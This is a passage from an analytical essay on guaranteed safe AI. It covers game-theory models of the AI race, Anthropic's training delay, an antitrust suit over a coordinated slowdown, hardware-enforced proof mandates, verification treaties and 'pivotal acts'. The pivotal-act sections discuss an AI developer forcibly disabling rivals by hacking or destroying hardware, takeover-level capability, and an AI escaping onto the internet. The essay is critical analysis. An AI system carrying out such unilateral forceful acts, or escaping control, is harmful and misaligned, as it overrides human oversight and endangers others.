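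A programme that only just met both targets would therefore fall slightly short of the conditions for a stag hunt. If the safe path lasted 15 years, it would have to earn about 9% of normal returns to meet them. At 13 years it could earn nothing and still meet them, because the value after the restrictions end already comes to 51%. In this model, shortening the safe path matters much more than making it profitable while the restrictions apply.

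Two of ARIA's three points describe perceptions, because players act on what they believe. In theory, a convincing demonstration on one power grid could persuade both sides that the safe path is shorter than they had thought, and so change how they act before anyone has built a general-purpose safe system.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 50% accident rate is not based on evidence. Dalrymple calls it "minimally confident" and argues in a footnote that if the true probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, a guess of 50% can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points, while any other guess could be wrong by more. This is a reasonable way to choose a number when nothing is known, but developers have their own opinions about how dangerous their systems are, and they choose how to play based on those opinions.

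In the ten-year case, the game is a stag hunt only if both players put the mainstream accident rate above about 34%. In the 13-year case the threshold is 47%, so even a slightly more optimistic developer would see a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who believed the risk was 10% would want to race even if the safe path took only three years.

The dangerous valley reappears on a larger scale. Suppose better conventional safety work cuts the mainstream accident rate from 50% to 30% in the ten-year case. Racing against a safe rival is now worth 0.70, more than the 0.66 from mutual safety, so mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium. Both players race and get 0.39 each. If they would otherwise have cooperated, the improvement makes both worse off.

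Dalrymple varies the accident rate in a second chart, using a discount rate of 1% a year as suitable for the distant future. At that discount rate, *a* rises to about 92%, and the game is a stag hunt at any accident rate between roughly 9% and 90%. Above that range, even a player who expects the rival to race prefers the safe path. Patience therefore helps a great deal, but companies probably don't have it. If a company's investors expect 15% a year, *a* in the ten-year case drops to 37%, which puts the company back in a prisoner's dilemma.

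The model also generously assumes that the loser gets 99% of what a safe winner gets, which means the winner gives almost half the benefits to its rival. If the loser expected only half of what the winner gets, mutual safety in the ten-year case would be worth 0.495 to each player, and racing against a safe rival would be worth 0.492. In the 13-year case, racing would be clearly better. The model therefore depends on a credible promise to share as well as on safe technology.

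Dalrymple introduces the game as a way to weigh accidents against misuse and lost revenue, but the game has no separate term for misuse. A danger that affected both paths equally would not change the players' choices, but a longer path gives other people more time to do harm. If a third developer, outside the game, had an unguaranteed system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk would be about 12% over a safe path of 13 years, compared with 3% over a race that ends in three. The difference is enough to turn the 13-year stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, unless the two players can use their safe systems to stop the third developer.

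Even a real stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on such dilemmas, points out that only the cooperative equilibrium requires agents to coordinate. ARIA's payoffs show how confident a player must be that the rival will be safe. Let q be the probability of that. In the ten-year case, the safe path is better if 0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) is greater than 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q), which requires q above 57%. A player who thinks the rival is as likely to race as not therefore does better by racing too. In the 13-year case, q must exceed 87%.

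More players make this harder. With four rivals and the same payoffs, a player in the ten-year case needs to be 57% sure that all four will be safe. If the rivals choose independently, the player needs to be about 87% sure of each one, or about 96% sure in the 13-year case. Certificates that rivals can check for themselves could provide some of this confidence.

### Other models of the race

A decade earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a similar race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows as the teams learn more about one another.

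A simple two-team version shows how knowledge can do harm. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and 1. It chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher skill minus safety wins. Each team cares only about winning safely.

If neither team knows any skill levels, including its own, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that raised its level would lose more in its chance of winning than it gained in safety, and one that lowered it would lose more in safety than it gained in its chance of winning. If both teams know both skill levels, the weaker team abandons its precautions in the hope of winning, and the stronger team takes only as much safety as its lead allows. With random skill levels, that lead is a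 third on average, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

Four teams that know nothing would choose a safety level of 0.25, which makes disaster 75% likely. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. If two such teams each valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own, both would take full precautions.

ARIA's b, the share of value a player keeps after losing to a mainstream rival, measures much the same thing as enmity. It doesn't affect whether mutual safety is stable, but it does affect how much trust a player needs. In the ten-year case, raising b from 10% to 50% lowers the required confidence from 57% to 41%, because a betrayed player loses less.

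Information about a rival's capability is dangerous in one model, while players in the other, a stag hunt, need to know whether the rival is being careful. An inspection scheme that revealed both capability and care could make matters worse, particularly between closely matched rivals. A certificate showing only that a system met its specification would be less of a problem.

Later writers disagree about which game describes the AI race. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, while the LessWrong post argues that it is a stag hunt. The post's author adds in a comment that the race becomes a deadlock if the chance of doom is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm from losing. ARIA's 13-year case also becomes a deadlock if the mainstream accident rate is below about 3%. Much of the disagreement is therefore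 about how dangerous the technology is, which game theory cannot settle.

All these models also leave out some real options. Companies make the choice again with every new system, so a company that sees a rival cut corners can respond next time. That can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if companies can see what their rivals are doing and no single race is decisive. Companies can also slow down a little without giving up the race.

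### Anthropic's six-week delay

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

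Six weeks is a safety tax in the form of time, though it does not provide a quantitative guarantee. Amodei called it substantial because the gap between American developers is seldom longer than a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. ARIA's safe path would take 10 to 13 years, at least ten times the longest lead Amodei mentioned, so no company could take that path alone and expect to stay ahead.

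The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. New shares often move sharply for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that the market rewards caution.

The delay seems to slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research and development. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect, but even a week would be a small fraction of the six-week delay.

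Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. This targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. Lifland's forecasts suggest that waiting periods accomplish more than the training delay:

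| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Amodei has proposed the longer wait as a legal requirement, whereas the shorter one is a single company's choice.

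Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of ability, the waits would total only 84 days. Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

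Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies usually took more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

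If skilled staff prefer careful employers, a company that skips safety will find it harder to recruit them, so the safety tax is lower than it looks. Mowshowitz finds this dynamic appealing but replies that Anthropic also takes part in the race to superintelligence, which pushes others to go faster. The recruitment effect seems most likely to spread practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice. It seems very unlikely to persuade a company to restrict its best systems for ten years.

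Lifland and Amodei also differ about the danger itself. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is too short to allow this without an international agreement. In ARIA's game, someone with Amodei's view expects a fairly low accident rate from careful mainstream development and has little reason to choose a long, safe path. Someone with Lifland's view has a strong reason to choose it, but only if the rival does the same.

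### The lawsuit over slowing down

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement describes a situation that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt predict, in which many people inside the companies would accept a slower pace, but not if they had to slow down alone.

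Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all US subscribers to these services.

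The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous".

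If the court accepted this reading, a company could lawfully switch to the safe path alone, but competitors could not agree to switch together. In ARIA's game, a company that switches while its rival keeps racing sees its payoff fall from 0.28 to 0.08. If both switch, each company's payoff rises to 0.66, but they would first need some assurance from each other, and exchanging assurances could count as an agreement.

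The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also argues on safety grounds that private deals between powerful companies are a poor way to control a dangerous technology. This argument has some merit, because companies that agree to release new models less often may save money whether or not anyone is safer, and customers cannot easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. An agreement on a published specification, with certificates that outsiders could check, would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower.

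Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. That is true of safety work each company can do by itself, such as the six-week delay, but much less clear for a commitment that a company would make only if its rivals were bound by it too.

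A waiver would also cover only American competitors. In his essay, Amodei mentioned wanting to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, and the newspaper China Daily likened the proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. A Chinese developer who read the essay that way would have little reason to think that American companies would hold back if it did.

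## Whether the agendas depend on governance

American AI companies may break antitrust law if they agree to slow down together, and their agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Governments can make rules for every company in their territory and negotiate with one another about companies elsewhere. Research on guaranteed safe AI might depend on such governance in three ways. Without it, guarantees might not be valid, developers might not adopt them, or the world might remain unsafe even if many developers had them.

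### Validity, adoption and a safe world

A proof about a grid controller holds whether or not any law mentions it. Some guarantees depend on people enforcing their assumptions, for example through an identity check that keeps attackers away from a laboratory's AI or a rule against connecting a third battery controller. But a security office or a grid operator can enforce these without a government's help. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable risk, but only "ideally" through collective deliberation. If engineers chose the limit alone, the mathematics would still hold, but the people exposed to the risk would have less reason to accept it.

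Researchers differ more about adoption. In the original thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple relied mainly on commercial appeal, arguing that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. ARIA therefore planned to fund teams that would put guaranteed systems into real use and show that customers wanted them. In their joint paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also say that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, which requires someone with the power to refuse it.

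Bengio and colleagues ask researchers, developers and policymakers to favour AI without goals. They invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution where a harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. The principle has guided policy on geoengineering and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They also observe that competitive pressure makes developers less cautious, so persuasion alone will probably not work on all of them.

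All these researchers accept that guarantees alone will not make the world safe. Dalrymple and colleagues write that technical solutions are "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented", and Bengio and colleagues include law among their measures against misuse. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world.

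### A mandate that the chip enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Their proposal uses proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Before the program runs, a secure component in the computer checks the proof and blocks the program if the proof is invalid. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may take enormous effort. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of code, few enough for a person to inspect.

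Other machines could make the same check. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under this proposal, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before doing anything, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

A hardware mandate would also deal with copies and careless developers, which a guarantee for a single system cannot do. If a thief stole a model's weights, or one of twenty developers declined to seek a certificate, no powerful computer would run the stolen or uncertified model. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that combining the mandate with such guarantees could "eliminate misuse". That claim is too strong even if the hardware works perfectly, because a true answer can pass every check in the system's specification and still help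 someone poison people.

The proposal depends on governance for everything else. Every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to comply with a worldwide standard. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that a company demonstrate a drug's safety before selling it, except that the chip would enforce the rule automatically. The comparison supports requiring approval in advance better than it supports requiring proof, because drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues consider evidence from testing too weak for advanced AI.

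Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that normal political processes can stop malicious people from running open models. They note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. Yet their remedy, a standard requiring a new component in chips, would itself need an unusually successful political process. Governments would have to agree on the standard and impose it before large numbers of unrestricted chips were in use, and the chips people already own would not contain the component. However, a government could watch a few chip factories more easily than millions of users.

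An attacker might also open the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that would detect changes in temperature, electric fields, acceleration and other signs of tampering, and make the chip erase its cryptographic keys. They concede that this creates a new weakness, because someone who cannot take control of a device may still be able to make it disable itself. On a power grid, a saboteur could cause a blackout by shaking a controller until it erased its keys, unless a backup took over.

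Someone must also decide what the chips will accept. Tegmark and Omohundro do not trust small groups with this, since an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. They propose higher-level rules, also enforced by hardware, that fix how people may change the other rules, for instance by a specified vote. But someone must still write the first rules and choose the voters. They treat governance as an open research problem and warn that companies have become good at capturing their regulators. A mechanism can also achieve little when the people in charge are careless. They report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

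### Certificates that rivals can check

Guarantees could also help governments reach agreements. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that countries ratified several nuclear treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes. A proof certificate allows similar verification for AI, since each side can run its own checker.

If two countries agreed to limit the computing used in any training run, outside experts checking compliance might need access to training methods, which are commercial and military secrets. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes that a data centre could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it had stayed below the limit.

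Hardware could enforce some limits directly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips that provably work only within a certain area, stop working after a set time, or obey a remote throttle or kill switch. They regard these as relatively easy targets because the specifications are simple. A specification such as "This chip stops working outside France" doesn't require a definition of harm or a model of human behaviour. However, the chip needs trustworthy sensors to determine where it is.

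Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification, doubts that a buyer could ever confirm that a proof applies to the machine they are using. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a customer of an online AI service cannot see it.

The reply is to combine the proof with hardware that reports which program it is running and signs the report with a secret key. This answers much of Dickson's objection, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. A manufacturer who kept a copy of the key could sign false reports. People must also trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware, as acknowledged in the reply. Rivals would therefore still need some inspection of factories and machines, though perhaps less than without certificates.

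### Systems that nobody declares

Even a perfect certificate describes only the system its owner chose to present. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival country has a secret AI project, and the rival then provides flawless certificates for all the systems it has declared. The rival could have done this just as easily with a secret project as without one, so the government's estimate should stay at 20%.

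Unlike the certificates, a search can change the probability that a secret project exists. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, and inspectors would find such a project four times out of five. If they find nothing, the probability falls to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. In ARIA's stag hunt with a 13-year safe path, a player needed to be at least 87% confident that the rival was holding back. The search would raise the government's confidence from 80% to about 95%, which is above that threshold.

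Nuclear inspectors can count the rare material that a bomb requires. An AI model's weights fit on a few disks, so the closest equivalent is the stock of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft treaty built around those chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

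If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the sixteen within that allowance perform 8 × 10^15 together. They would pass the monitoring threshold after roughly two weeks but would need roughly four years to reach the banned level. Fifty such groups could reach the banned level in about a month if their owners found an efficient way to train one model across all of them. The coalition would therefore have to watch for cooperation between small sites as well as for large ones.

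Better algorithms would weaken the limits too, because developers could train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The draft therefore also restricts some research, although ideas are much harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI or the spread of hardware could eventually make verification impossible, and they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

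None of these measures requires a quantitative guarantee. The draft limits how much computing a developer uses, regardless of what the resulting system would do. Dario Amodei's proposal for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days limits when a developer may use an improvement in further research. A company could comply with both without proving anything about its system's effects. Guarantees might matter more when governments decide whether to end a halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, and governments would need some way to test whether they can.

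### ARIA loses confidence in a consensus

ARIA once hoped that technical success would itself produce international agreement. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted to build a global scientific consensus that the safe path was feasible within 15 years, so that the race between rivals would become a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too.

The thesis also included some modest diplomacy. ARIA was exploring joint workshops, research visits and working groups with foreign counterparts. It would encourage its secure site to share information that other countries needed to make their systems compatible and safe. Dalrymple saw this as complementing Britain's AI Safety Institute, which informed policy directly. ARIA's research might give policymakers new options in three to ten years.

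By May 2026, ARIA had made two changes, and Ammann gave a different reason for each. ARIA moved its machine-learning money into tools because AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme also turned to resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, because "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely.

Six months earlier, in a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple had given a narrower explanation, attributing the change to AI progress, and ARIA had said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. AI progress alone would have justified cancelling the machine-learning work, but ARIA could still have promoted gatekeepers built on AI companies' models. Doubts about consensus would have undermined the original plan even if AI had advanced slowly.

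The reasons are probably connected, because consensus has to be "timely". If dangerous systems might arrive in five years instead of fifteen, negotiators have a third as long to reach agreement. Ammann does not explain what else, if anything, made consensus less likely.

Ammann's account of the original goal also differs slightly from the thesis. Dalrymple had written of a consensus that the safe path was feasible, whereas Ammann describes a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. A successful demonstration might persuade scientists that the path is feasible without persuading governments that gatekeepers should be mandatory, because a government can believe that gatekeepers work and still not want to restrict its own companies. The theory had this weakness from the start, and faster AI progress made it harder to ignore.

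Influencing governance is still part of the new plan. Ammann hopes that working systems with guarantees will gradually change what engineers, standards bodies and policy specialists think is achievable. But the programme can now be useful before their views change, because a country can protect its own infrastructure without waiting for its rivals.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a country that acts alone has to decide what must be proved about its systems. Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People's interests also conflict over these specifications and assumptions.

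Dalrymple and colleagues think that written specifications would make democratic oversight easier. In other dangerous industries, developers must list the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and regulators and the public can then dispute them. Society could also set a risk curve, which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, the curve might allow a blackout of a thousand homes once a year but a national blackout only once in ten thousand years.

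A national limit still has to be divided among systems. Suppose a country accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year from fifty AI systems together. If each gets an equal share, its limit is about 1 in 50,000. When a developer applies to add a fifty-first system, the authorities must either tighten the limits for the others or accept more risk.

ARIA gave this kind of question to social scientists. Dalrymple planned to fund two to four teams to study how affected groups could deliberate over acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system. According to ARIA's programme page, the technology should be governable through representative processes of collective deliberation. Both versions of the thesis also mention quantitative bargaining solutions, which are formulas for choosing a compromise. Ammann wants them to work even when nobody knows everyone's preferences exactly.

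The best-known formula, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, with each party's gain measured against what it would get if talks failed. Suppose factories that want cheap power and patients who depend on ventilators are choosing a specification for a grid controller. If they cannot agree, the controller stays out of service and neither side gains anything. The numbers are invented.

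| Specification | Patients' gain | Factories' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Loose | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Nash's formula selects the moderate specification, whereas adding up the gains would select the strict one, so choosing a formula means favoring one group over the other.

The outcome depends even more on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the company that built the controller is allowed to install the loose version anyway. The factories would be 5 worse off under the moderate specification than under the loose one, and 8 worse off under the strict one, so they would reject both. The patients would get the loose version, however carefully ARIA's social scientists had designed the discussion. Deliberation gives the patients influence only if some authority can keep the controller out of service until the parties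 agree.

Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is a better standard than a quick poll about one-in-a-million risks, which few people have thought about. But someone has to estimate what the public would conclude after reflection, and an operator could bias that estimate in its own favour. The affected public is also much easier to identify for a national grid than for an AI model used worldwide. Bengio and colleagues likewise leave open whose risk tolerances count when they say that a guardrail would block actions according to "our risk tolerances".

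### Whether the law should require a guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious argument for a legal requirement. They base it on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that a statement that holds in every possible case has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it will always stay safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro think this justifies spending a very large amount, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023.

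The argument is sound for the designers' mathematical model of a computer, but it gives a regulator little help with a particular system. A safe system may have a proof that nobody has found yet, and a law that required proof would have to reject it along with systems that have no proof because they are dangerous.

Dickson doubts that proofs can cover what matters, and expects any guarantee about AI in the physical world to apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of that world. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that its landing software would run correctly, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

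*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the model will be a simplification but argues that it can still be accurate. If a model only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees, it is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. An engineer can build a valid guarantee on such cautious claims without measuring every starting condition. This is a good answer to the objection that a guarantee needs a perfect model of the world, but a vaguer model makes the verifier reject more designs that would have been safe.

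The dispute over DNA synthesisers shows how large that burden could be. Dickson argues that nobody should expect a synthesiser that provably cannot make a harmful virus, because predicting the harm would require simulating the whole human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a narrower test. A verifier would check whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in, modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect a person.

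A legal requirement based on the test would also block some helpful gene therapies, and it would still not cover toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone. Even the narrower science may be far away. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal involving human biology requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that helps people write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone who used such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This is a serious problem for a company that adopts guarantees voluntarily. A law requiring guarantees would weaken the objection within one country, because domestic rivals would face the same restriction, but foreign rivals would not unless their governments passed similar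 laws.

The hardest problem for a general requirement is that guarantees are a poor fit for chatbots, as supporters of guarantees acknowledge. In their reply to the critics, they say that the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but that natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. A law that demanded a guarantee from every AI system would in effect ban chatbots unless it exempted them, and an exemption would leave some of the most widely used systems outside the requirement.

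For general-purpose AI, such a law would currently work much like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, since no developer has a quantitative guarantee for that kind of system. But it would lack the chip tracking and inspections that make their halt enforceable, so a government that wants a halt would do better to legislate for one directly.

A narrower requirement is easier to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of methods, from cheap tests to full proofs, and expect partial successes such as verified sensors and location limits to be useful even if the larger ambitions fail. A regulator could demand proof where the specification is clear, as it is for grid frequency, and rely on testing elsewhere. The regulator would also have to approve the specification and the world model, to prevent safety-washing.

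## Whether the agendas depend on a pivotal deployment

A regulator can keep a system without a safety guarantee off the market at home but cannot stop a developer in another country from releasing one. If governments fail to agree, a developer with a powerful safe system might use it to try to end the acute risk period, so that no one can any longer release an AI that causes a global catastrophe. Such a use is called a pivotal deployment.

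One laboratory could carry out a pivotal deployment alone, or many governments and companies could each carry out part of it. The deployment could take away other people's ability to build dangerous AI, or leave that ability alone and protect the public from the results. The extremes are a laboratory that secretly wipes its rivals' computers and a group of countries that jointly prepares vaccines against engineered viruses. A guarantee for either would have to cover a far harder task than running a power grid.

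### Why someone might have to act

The best-known argument for a pivotal deployment is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would still gain this ability later, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

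Building a safe system does not solve this problem. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also safe, but having one does not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

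Yudkowsky then argues that no act is both strong enough to work and weak enough to be safe. If people could stop every other developer by ordinary means, they would not need to wait for AI. An AI that succeeds where people cannot must find plans they could not have found, and that ability is dangerous if anything goes wrong. Developers also could not practise, because the owners of the chips would notice the first failed attempt to burn them.

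The claim about catching up has held up fairly well, since open-weight models now trail the best public ones by two to ten months. The step from "someone must stop the others" to "the first developer must do it" is weaker, because it assumes that nobody else will.

People also disagree about how much risk such an act could justify. Yudkowsky would accept a pivotal system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks almost everyone will die otherwise. Bengio says that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*).

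Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deployment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it does not, leaves a 5% risk of one from everyone else. The total risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 34%, so the deployment makes sense only to someone who thinks the risk of not deploying is higher. If a quantitative guarantee cut the 30% to 1%, the total would be about 6%. Many more people would think the deployment worthwhile, including some who overestimate the danger from their rivals or trust a faulty guarantee.

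### The case against planning one

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build unsafe AGI if the world lets every project continue. He rejects the conclusion that the first laboratory to succeed should shut the others down by force. He uses “force” to mean hacking into their computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the public with AI-made campaigns against them, or threatening any of these.

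Critch's main reply is that a company with a powerful AI does not have to use it against its rivals. Well before the company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

He also thinks the plan would do harm for years before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they would probably come to distrust their colleagues too. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could react. Staff who left would take news of the plan with them, and rivals who feared for their property and even their physical safety would race harder. Cooperation in ARIA's game relies on the loser expecting a share of a safe winner's gains,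 and a company wouldn't expect a share from a winner it thought would wreck its computers.

Critch objects to AI companies planning to build and use these tools, not to the tools themselves. He thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country develops AGI recklessly.

One commenter on the post replied that people who favour a pivotal act usually imagine a world much like the present one, in which most institutions are not worried, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether outsiders can be persuaded in time. The break-in at Hugging Face gave outsiders an unplanned demonstration of the kind Critch had in mind, but Scher and colleagues,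 writing in 2026, saw no political will yet for an international halt.

Even if persuasion fails, Critch's warning about fear still applies. A plan that frightens rivals into racing harder leaves less time to carry it out. A process shared among many countries would cause less alarm, but its members would have to decide what to do about countries that refuse to join. If the members voted to disable such a country's chips, the vote would make little difference to that country.

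### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple made a pivotal deployment the purpose of his first plan for guaranteed safe AI, which he published in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. In *AI Neorealism* (2022), he asked how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. He put aside the question of how to align AI with everything people value, which he thought would take too long to answer.

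Dalrymple considered a strategy good if it would leave a large enough coalition of decision-makers much better off than they would otherwise be, judged by the preferences they would have if well informed. "Large enough" meant roughly a weighted majority of the people whose choices about AI matter. This describes a process more than a unilateral act, and he was optimistic about negotiating it because every member of the coalition would gain. But a majority can leave out the developers whom the deployment is supposed to stop.

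The system itself appears in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). It would work in five stages:

1. AI services help scientists write a world model, and people review each part of it.
2. Other AI services help people express their requirements in the model's language. They also search for futures that meet the requirements but that people would hate.
3. Training produces candidate policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and a verified simulator looks for the worst ways each one could go wrong.
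4. A bargaining formula selects a policy. Representatives compare its expected results with the world's present course, then decide together whether to deploy it.
5. The chosen policy makes the high-level decisions and delegates detailed work to short-lived systems with narrow tasks.

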